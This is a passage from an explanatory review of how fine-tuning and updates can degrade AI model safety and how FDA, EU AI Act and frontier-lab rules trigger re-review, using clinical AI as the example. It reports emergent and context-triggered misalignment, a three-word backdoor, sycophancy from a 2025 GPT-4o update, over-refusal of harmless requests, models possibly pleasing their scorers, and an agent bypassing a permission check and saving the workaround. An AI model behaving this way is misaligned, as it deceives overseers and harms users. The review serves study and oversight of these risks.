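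These models are now old, and few people ask a program that drafts discharge summaries for help with fraud. But the hospital's training examples would probably look more like Alpaca than like an attack, and nobody reading them would see a reason to retest refusals. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, describes a similar problem with ordinary work. Fine-tuning two models on text unrelated to programming made their code less secure, but the code worked as well as before or better, so a buyer who checked only whether it ran would have accepted both models.

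### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In work reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The users in the training examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend.

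The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. The table gives the average alignment scores.

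| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered every model's score. Training on secure code lowered the scores of both Qwen models by several points but not those of the two OpenAI models. The cause of that difference isn't clear, because Costa and Vicente changed all the parameters of the OpenAI models through OpenAI's own service and trained only a small add-on for the others.

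The four models also answered 228 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, and none had lost a detectable amount of knowledge after training on insecure code. A hospital that retested such a successor with exam questions, as boards retest internists, might have found nothing wrong.

Even training on secure code made the models less consistent. Costa and Vicente had each model play 100 different characters and answer the same questionnaire about moral values ten times as each one. Their measure of how closely the repeated answers agreed fell by 60% on average after training on secure code and by 75% after training on insecure code. With secure code, most of the answers that varied moved by only one point on the scale, while insecure code more often produced a completely different answer. A model can therefore become less predictable while its average score stays the same.

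#### How general the effect is

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect more broadly that November. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause it, then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, since a model that learned to give bad medical advice would naturally give more of it. For each behaviour they calculated:

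shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

The shift is the increase in a model's rate of misbehaviour divided by the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. A model that misbehaved in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards would have a shift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size made no clear difference. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may come from reduced competence.

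The eight usual questions showed fairly well how much a model had changed overall, but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Averaged over these models, fine-tuning on insecure code, the original cause of the effect, produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

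Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is so dependable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they trained a single model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the second round did have an effect. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers claimed.

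If the length of the training answers can decide whether a model recovers, reading the training data won't show the person approving an update how the model will behave. Rao and colleagues also tried a standard test of harmful requests on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal, although the models misbehaved when people asked them innocent questions. A test of refusals like that of Qi and colleagues could therefore miss emergent misalignment, and a test with innocent questions could miss weakened refusals.

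It may be possible to predict the effects of fine-tuning better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment score on that question afterwards.

### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

A developer who finds bad examples in the training data might add many good ones, or train the model on good examples afterwards. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried both remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The remedies appeared to work on the eight usual questions. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time.

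The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code, a format that resembled the bad training examples. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rates were still 22.3% and 31.2%. Training on up to 10,000 good examples after the insecure code did not remove the problem either.

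In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered ordinary questions normally and scored as well as before on a standard test of truthfulness. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

A third remedy is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise, so that it doesn't learn to behave that way in general. This also worked on the usual questions, but wording similar to the training instruction could still trigger the misbehaviour. All three remedies reduced the problem, so developers have good reason to use them, but they can also make a faulty model pass its tests.

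Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on old records, and one clinic's records contain many bad prescribing decisions. The new version might do well on general test cases and badly on notes written in that clinic's style. Nobody has shown this in a hospital, but the experiments give a reason to include test cases that closely resemble the training data. A malicious supplier could also hide such a fault on purpose. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers when a request contained three chosen words. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the words and to 63.3% of the same requests with them.

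### An audit of models that people share

Experimenters often choose training data to provoke an effect, so their results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning does harm. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead tested 12 models that people had published on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. It compared them with the official instruction-trained versions of the same two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. It scored each model out of 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning.

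The eight Llama models were on average 4.9 points worse at refusing harmful requests. Two of them accounted for most of that loss, including the base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. Without those two, the average loss is about 1.3 points. One model, Vikhr-Instruct, became 6.2 points safer.

The four Qwen models had barely changed on harmful requests, but they were 20.1 points worse at accepting harmless ones. One refused harmful requests 18.5 points more often than the official version but was 29.7 points worse at accepting harmless ones. It would have looked like a great improvement on a test of harmful requests alone. Refusing harmless requests can also be unsafe on a ward, for example when a program won't summarise the notes of a patient who took an overdose.

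Both groups lost about nine points of general ability. Han and Takahashi picked the models by hand and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so the averages don't describe a typical fine-tune. The makers' posted descriptions, whether or not they mentioned safety, were a poor guide to the results.

### When the same recipe gives different models

A hospital might approve a sepsis alarm and then repeat the same training procedure each year. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) examined how much the results of such repeats differ. They define the recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except chance: the starting model, data, settings and software. Chance still affects which examples a run uses, their order and the starting values of any new parameters.

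Researchers tested 36 recipes for a model that detects invented answers and ran each recipe 59 times. A run failed if its accuracy, averaged over true and invented answers, was below 70%. One recipe averaged 88.4%, well above that threshold, but 12 of its 59 runs failed. Several of the failed runs were close to guessing, most of the other runs reached about 97%, and hardly any scored near the average.

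Twenty-seven recipes averaged above 70%, and 15 of those failed in more than one run in ten. These failures are easy to overlook in use because a detector that never raises an alarm looks the same as one with nothing to find. A failed sepsis alarm could stay silent in the same way.

Training settings that were reliable on one task could also be unreliable on another. BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model, passed in all 59 runs on the original questions, but when Choi and colleagues trained it with the same settings on conversations, it failed in 20 of 29 runs. For another model, training longer in smaller steps, along with some other changes, cut the failure rate from 21% to 2%.

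The study measured accuracy, so nobody knows whether safety varies as much between runs. The finding still weakens some of the evidence above. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset, as did Costa and Vicente in their main comparison, so one unusual run could distort a model's result. Dubiński and colleagues trained three to six models for each mixture of data and still found the effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation for their result.

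Model publishers rarely give buyers the information needed to judge this. Choi and colleagues checked the descriptions of 300 popular fine-tuned models. Only three included results from more than one run, and none included a failure rate for training.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT, which used the model, had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

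OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

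The company reviewed the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert staff who tried the model said that it felt slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy.

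OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules discouraged sycophancy. The company gave more weight to users' reactions than to its experts' doubts and released the update.

The trial with users was also weak because it measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win, so the fault itself could have raised the score. Similarly, a doctor who began prescribing antibiotics for every cold might well get better ratings from patients.

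OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It had expected this update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so a clinic using the model that weekend could easily have been unaware of the change.

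OpenAI published this account of its own mistake within a week of the rollback. It reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. There is less doubt about what the release tests missed.

### Worse answers from an unchanged model

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked poorer responses too often.

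The first fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025). A second affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at the peak. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company later found the second fault had also affected a third model, Opus 3.

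Anthropic admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice. Intermittent faults are hard to catch with a short test. If a fault affects one request in a hundred, a hospital that reruns 50 saved cases has a 60% chance of not meeting it at all:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Even if one answer went wrong, staff might take it for an ordinary mistake. A rule that required re-vetting only after retraining would not have covered these faults, because the models themselves had not changed. Users noticed the decline during their daily work. A hospital would have to keep checking real output between updates, much as it is supposed to monitor its doctors between reappointments.

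### When a change makes a model safer

A new version can also be an improvement. In Han and Takahashi's audit, Vikhr-Instruct scored 11.6 points higher than the official model at refusing to help with cyberattacks, and it was also better at refusing other harmful requests. It accepted harmless requests about as often as before, but scored 5.4 points lower on general ability.

Restrictions can therefore go out of date, just as permissions can. A hospital might have barred a program from its records system because the program opened files without permission during tests. If a new version no longer did this, the hospital would have good reason to reconsider the ban.

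Some of the improvement might appear only in tests, though. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, so a model could learn to please whoever is scoring it and behave differently in real use. If longer training strengthened that habit, the same high test score would be weaker evidence of good behaviour for the successor than for its predecessor.

Developers can also repair a model after somebody else has changed it. Han and Takahashi built a small add-on from the official Llama model and attached it to the eight models in their audit without retraining them. The average score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.5 points, more than those models had lost, and other abilities hardly changed. On the Qwen models, gains in safety came with more refusals of harmless requests and a greater loss of general ability. Han and Takahashi were testing their own method, and they did not test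 it against people determined to get round it.

### Systems that change while in use

Some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) save notes and procedures from one job and use them in the next, so their behaviour can change without a developer releasing an update. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent that gets round a permission check, finishes its task and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. The agent may use that skill in later tasks, even after the original reason for it has gone.

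Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers on such systems. They cite evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe, but found few studies that checked whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. Gong and colleagues also leave open whether protections survive a long series of different updates. Most of the experiments above involve one or two rounds of training, whereas a hospital might keep a system for years, through dozens of updates.

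### Changes that left earlier results intact

The experiments can show what caused a change, because the researchers compared copies of one model that differed only in their training. But the researchers chose the data and usually a small set of questions, so the results don't measure how often such changes happen in practice. The two incidents involved products in everyday use and revealed problems that the companies hadn't thought to test for. However, OpenAI's update changed several things at once, and incidents become public only when somebody notices a fault and the company explains it, so there is much less evidence about successful updates.

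Neither the experiments nor the deployed updates show a type of training that reliably leaves earlier safety results intact. The most encouraging results come from the control groups. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also kept their alignment scores after training on secure code, though their answers became less consistent.

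These results seem to conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, who found that harmless data did weaken refusals. The models in the later studies are newer, and good answers to risky prompts may preserve caution better than a general collection of instructions. The training may also have been gentler. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, so a developer can't safely assume that a new set of harmless data will have the same effect as the controls.

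Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed even after training on bad data. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training add-on reached too little of the model, because it doesn't alter how most of the layers process text. Another fine-tuning method might have had more effect, though the model may also be unusually stable.

Restoring an earlier version is the safest change, though this is a logical inference rather than an experimental finding. The restored model has the same parameters its developer tested, so the old results should apply again, provided that the instructions, tools and serving software are also the same. The same reasoning applies to removing an add-on from an otherwise unchanged model. OpenAI could undo its April update in about a day because it still had the previous version.

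## Rules that decide when a changed AI system must be reviewed again

When a company modifies an AI system, it usually decides first whether anyone else must review the system again. This is true of medical devices in the United States, high-risk systems in the European Union and the most capable general-purpose models. The rules differ more in what triggers a review and in how much evidence from the old version the company may reuse for the new one.

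### When a medical device needs a new application

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, as a sepsis alarm normally would. But FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that some uses of generative AI in health care fall outside its authority. A program that only drafts discharge summaries might be an example.

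Most devices that the FDA reviews go through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker must file a new 510(k) for a later change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change to its intended use. This requirement also covers changes that significantly improve safety or effectiveness.

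FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives makers a series of questions to work through. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to the specification the FDA last cleared, is unlikely to need a new application. A new application is likely if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the device's existing safeguards don't control?
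- Does preventing serious harm now require a new or different safeguard?
- Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job?

If every answer is no, the maker records its reasoning, files it and releases the update. FDA inspectors can ask for the file later.

The maker must test the change either way, but a change that *could* have a significant effect legally requires an application for review even if the tests find nothing unexpected. This rule is sensible for AI because several of the faults in fine-tuned models appeared only when researchers asked questions outside the usual tests.

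The maker must also compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, however many updates have come between them. Suppose a sepsis alarm detects 92% of cases when the FDA clears it, and each of five updates lowers that by one percentage point. Each version is only slightly worse than the one before, but after the fifth update the alarm detects only 87%. Comparing it with the cleared version shows the whole loss, and the maker must apply for clearance again once the combined effect becomes significant.

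The 2017 guidance fits ordinary software better than neural networks in one respect. The FDA advises that a change is less likely to have side effects in a program built from separate modules than in code without clear boundaries. A neural network has no such boundaries between its tasks, so a maker can seldom assume that retraining will affect only the intended task.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

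A company that retrains its alarm every year could have to file a new application each time. In December 2022 Congress gave makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with the device and can later make the listed changes without returning to the FDA if it follows the plan. The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes the same basic arrangement.

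The plan has three parts, the first of which lists the modifications. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for patients underrepresented in the original data. The maker also says how often updates will come, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

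The second part is the protocol for making and testing each change. It covers data collection, the retraining method, the tests and pass marks, and the release of the update. The developers must not have access to the test data while building the new version, and those data should generally come from different hospitals. The maker compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent one. The protocol also explains how the maker will inform users, watch for problems after release and, where applicable, restore an earlier version.

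The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each modification alone and of all of them together. The combined assessment matters because changes that look harmless separately can interact, as OpenAI believes happened with its sycophantic update in April 2025.

#### One retraining, from plan to release

The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. Under the maker's plan, the retrained version must show a statistically significant drop in false alarms and keep its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) within a set margin of the original device's.

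The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The maker must then show that the new version detects more than 87%. It collects new data, retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 episodes it has kept aside. The new version detects 895 of them, or 89.5%. If we treat the original 90% as exact, the 95% confidence interval is:

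0.895 ± 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) = 87.6% to 91.4%

The whole interval lies above 87%, so the new version meets the sensitivity requirement. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker updates the labelling, tells users how performance has changed, documents the work and releases the new version without a new FDA decision.

With only 200 test episodes, the same 89.5% would give an interval from 85.3% to 93.7%, and the new version would fail. The FDA wants the plan to state that the maker will then record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. Otherwise, hospitals keep the old version. A maker that released the failed version would break the law, and the FDA could seek an injunction or seize the product.

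An unexpected improvement can also fall outside a device's plan. In another version of the example, the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins. The maker must file a new application before advertising this, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A change listed in the plan can also need a new application if the maker departs from the protocol. In the FDA's example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol.

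#### What the plan leaves to the maker

The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes made properly under the plan when the maker submits a later application, but it asks for a summary of them so that it understands the current device. Changing the plan itself will generally require a new application. The FDA's approval of the procedure therefore carries over from one version to the next, but the maker has to produce new evidence about each version.

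A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a little like a physician's re-entry agreement, since both set conditions before anyone knows how the changed product or the returning doctor will perform. But a supervisor reports on the doctor, while under a PCCP the maker tests its own product, and the FDA may not look at the results until an inspection or the next application.

The plan's pass mark also applies to one trained model at a time. Choi and colleagues found that identical training procedures sometimes produce failed models, and they point out that a single pass doesn't show how often the procedure fails. They propose a "recipe card" on which whoever trains the model reports every run, including discarded ones, along with how many runs missed the required standard and an upper limit on the likely failure rate. The FDA could ask for something similar before approving a plan for annual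 retraining.

PCCPs suit a device with one narrow task and a clear measure of success, but they are harder to use for a product built on another company's foundation model. The FDA noted in a 2024 paper on generative AI that such products may depend on models that change rapidly and are not themselves medical devices. The product's maker can't list changes that the other company hasn't told it about. It could insist on a fixed version of the model, but only until the other company retires it. In a discussion paper announced in August (FDA, 2026), the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate these products.

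### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

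Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

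Retraining that was planned for in the first assessment can go ahead without a new one, even if it replaces every parameter. Suppose a company plans to retrain its hospital triage software every January, and its first assessment describes the data, the tests and the range of acceptable performance. The January update would not normally be a substantial modification. If the company instead retrained the software in response to an unexpected problem, and the new version no longer met the accuracy the company had declared, the software would need a new assessment. In both cases, the company must still manage risks and monitor the system.

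This resembles a PCCP, but the provider often faces less outside scrutiny. Many AI medical devices need an assessment by an independent organisation, which can examine the plan. For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, providers assess their own systems. A provider could therefore write a plan that allows broad changes, approve it and later decide that an update falls within it. Regulators can challenge that decision afterwards, but the provider does not need outside approval first.

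Anyone other than the original provider who makes a substantial modification to a system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that fine-tunes high-risk software in a way its supplier never planned could become responsible for the conformity assessment. The hospital therefore has good reason to ask the supplier which changes the original assessment allows.

#### When the high-risk duties begin

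None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for systems listed in Annex III, which include those used to triage emergency patients, were due to take effect in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. Until then, Europe's existing medical device rules govern changes to those devices.

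The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A significant design change would bring an older system's first review under the Act. A company might put off a useful update to avoid that review, much as grandfathered physicians have little reason to volunteer for MOC.

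### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models (in effect, foundation models), and the 2026 amendment did not delay them. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a person or company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model in the Commission's most powerful class and a third of 10²³ for others. For models outside that class, the new provider has to document only the modification.

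Very few fine-tunes come anywhere near this threshold. Take the experiment in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 harmless examples. Meta had trained the original on about two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If we allow 200 tokens for each example, one pass through Alpaca comes to roughly ten million. Each token takes about the same amount of compute in both kinds of training, so the fine-tune used this share of the original compute:

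10 million / 2 trillion = 0.000005, or 0.0005%

The Llama-2-7b fine-tune used less than 1/60,000 of the threshold compute, yet it made the model give harmful answers far more often. Llama-2-7b is slightly too small to count as a general-purpose model under the guidelines, but newer models train on far more text, so the same fine-tune would use an even smaller share of their compute.

The Commission's rule is easier to defend as a way of allocating paperwork. If everyone who fine-tuned a model counted as a new provider, thousands of hospitals, small companies and hobbyists would have to produce documents about models they had barely altered, with little benefit. A company can also calculate compute before training. But compute is a very poor guide to whether a changed model needs testing again, and a hospital should not treat being below the threshold as evidence that a fine-tune is safe.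 The duties for high-risk systems do not depend on compute, so once they apply, a small fine-tune could still be a substantial modification.

The guidelines treat the original provider differently. Any changes that provider makes to a model after the main training run count as development of the same model, not a new one, however much compute they use. The provider must therefore keep its documents and risk assessment up to date.

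### What makes frontier developers evaluate a model again

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when their most capable models need stronger safeguards. These frameworks cover severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, rather than the quality of discharge summaries, but they also need rules for when an assessment of one model covers the next. All three companies initially tied new evaluations to effective compute, a measure of training that also accounts for more efficient methods.

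| Developer | First trigger for new evaluations | Later triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | 2024: a fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements. 2026: a risk report every three to six months, and a published analysis of any significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | 2023: every twofold rise in effective compute, or a major advance in methods | 2025: every new frontier model released outside the company, and changes that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable |
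| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning | 2025: the first outside release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance |

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The company explained that the shorter interval had pushed its staff to run evaluations often when they could have been making them more thorough. Hospitals' scheduled evaluations of doctors can have the same problem.

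Anthropic's policy did not require a new full assessment of Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. The company decided that the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, which had undergone a full assessment, because it had reached neither the fourfold rise nor the six-month threshold. Anthropic ran some of the tests anyway and kept the same safeguards.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may evaluate a model again if it starts to let customers fine-tune the model, publishes its parameters or adds significant features, because any of these changes can make earlier results inapplicable. Minor updates and smaller copies of a model need a new evaluation only if their abilities increase unexpectedly. The framework does not call for a new evaluation each time a customer fine-tunes a model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies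 its major models, saying the model was not a frontier model.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, a company that has signed the safety chapter can also skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has gone through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of the relevant abilities.

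A review trigger based mainly on ability is reasonable for dangers that depend on what a model can do. If the predecessor couldn't help a beginner make a weapon, and the successor is no more capable, the earlier result probably holds. The trigger is much less reasonable for dangers that depend on how the model tends to behave. In the fine-tuning experiments, models became deceptive or stopped refusing harmful requests without becoming more capable, and OpenAI's sycophantic update had nothing to do with dangerous abilities. Such a trigger could miss all of these changes. Anthropic's regular risk reports offer some protection, because they also cover misaligned behaviour and are issued even when ability has not risen.

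The newer triggers also leave more to each company's judgement. Effective compute was a number, though outsiders could rarely check it, and it became less informative as companies found ways to improve models after the main training run. Words such as "meaningful" and "material" can cover those improvements, but they let the company that wants to release a model decide whether the change is big enough to delay the release. The FDA's test is similarly vague, but the agency can inspect a device maker's reasoning and overrule its decision.

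### A program that falls between the rules

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes its discharge-summary program on a few thousand of its own records. The program may not count as a medical device in the United States. It may not count as high-risk in Europe either, where the fine-tune would also use far too little compute to make the hospital a provider of the underlying model. The company that built that model might have tested whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks, but it would have no reason to test whether the hospital's version omits a patient's allergies. If the hospital wants the new version reviewed before staff use it, it will have to require the review itself.

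## Proposals to license and recertify clinical AI as clinicians are

A hospital that has to arrange its own review of an AI system already has a procedure for judging doctors, whom it can't fully inspect either. Since late 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed treating clinical AI similarly, with entry exams, supervised practice, a defined scope and a licence that a board can revoke. The FDA is considering parts of the idea. The proposals describe in detail how a system would earn its first approval, but give much less detail about what happens when its model changes.

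### A licence with an expiry date

In November 2025, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that generative AI should be licensed much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the proposal responds to a limit of device rules, which work best when one manufacturer makes a tool for one narrow task. A newer product may combine one company's foundation model with a second company's fine-tuning and plug-ins from others, so nobody is clearly accountable for the whole.

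Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard made a similar proposal in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. Google, where Patel is a senior director responsible for digital health strategy and regulation, has a commercial interest in how governments treat these products. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, quotes them calling their plan "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism". In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a third version in *JAMA*, aimed mainly at systems that plan and carry out care without a human supervising each step.

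| | Bressman and colleagues | Patel and Blumenthal | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | Technical tests of each ability the system needs | The certification exams that clinicians take | At or above the recent human median on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant board exams |
| Supervised start | A pilot at an accredited centre | Supervision by expert clinicians, as in a residency | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
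| Later review | Updated benchmarks every year, plus data on clinical performance | Retraining and certification over time | Renewal every one or two years, plus ongoing monitoring |
| Who decides | A federal digital licensing board, sharing the work with the FDA and state medical boards | The FDA or a new public-private board | A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight |

Bergman described to Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The licence would cover only that setting. The system could take a patient's history and recommend next steps, but could not prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

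An expiry date would add to the current rules, because a device the FDA has cleared can stay on the market indefinitely without renewal. A yearly test with new questions would also show when a system that nobody updates has fallen behind.

Renewing a licence on a fixed schedule is much less useful for catching a bad update. If faulty updates arrive at random times, a yearly test comes six months after the fault on average, and a test every two years comes a year after it. OpenAI's sycophantic update and Anthropic's server faults could both have started and ended between two renewals without affecting the licence. Ongoing monitoring might have caught them, but then patients would be protected by the monitoring rather than the renewal.

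Patel and Blumenthal's plan, which pairs retraining with certification, comes closest to reviewing a system whenever it changes. If every retraining led to a new certification, the plan would cover many modifications, though not changes to instructions or serving software. But retraining can change a model far more than a refresher course changes a doctor.

The same difficulty affects discipline. Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, a board could put a system on probation, require the developer to patch the model or add safeguards, and list the case in a public database. The patched model would be a successor that might have new faults, so the board would need to test it before it was used with patients again. Penn LDI's outline of the plan doesn't include this step. It does let a hospital's own AI committee withdraw a privilege or switch off a model that misses local quality thresholds,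 and the committee could act much sooner than a federal board.

### What the FDA is considering

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, discusses the comparison with clinicians. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The agency leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything it describes. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's briefing, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). After its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA took years to produce its main guidance, but it accepted the first PCCPs, the advance plans for device changes, as early as 2020. It could again make individual decisions before it issues general rules.

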